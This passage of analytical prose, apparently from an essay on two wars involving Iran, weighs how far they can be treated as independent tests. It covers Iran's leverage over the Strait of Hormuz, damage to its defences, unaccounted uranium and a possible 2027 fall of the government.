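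Iran's position was also unusual, because few weak states border a waterway as important as the Strait of Hormuz. A country without that leverage might have had to accept the attackers' terms in March, and the opening strikes would then have looked decisive.

The two wars are not independent tests, because the same governments fought both and the first shaped the second. In the first war, Iran's defences were damaged, the attackers learned what worked, and the uranium was left unaccounted for. No comparable war exists in which Iran struck first or the United States attacked without AI. The second war is not over. If the blockade brings down the Iranian government in 2027, historians may date the government's defeat to the first night, even though it held out for months afterwards.
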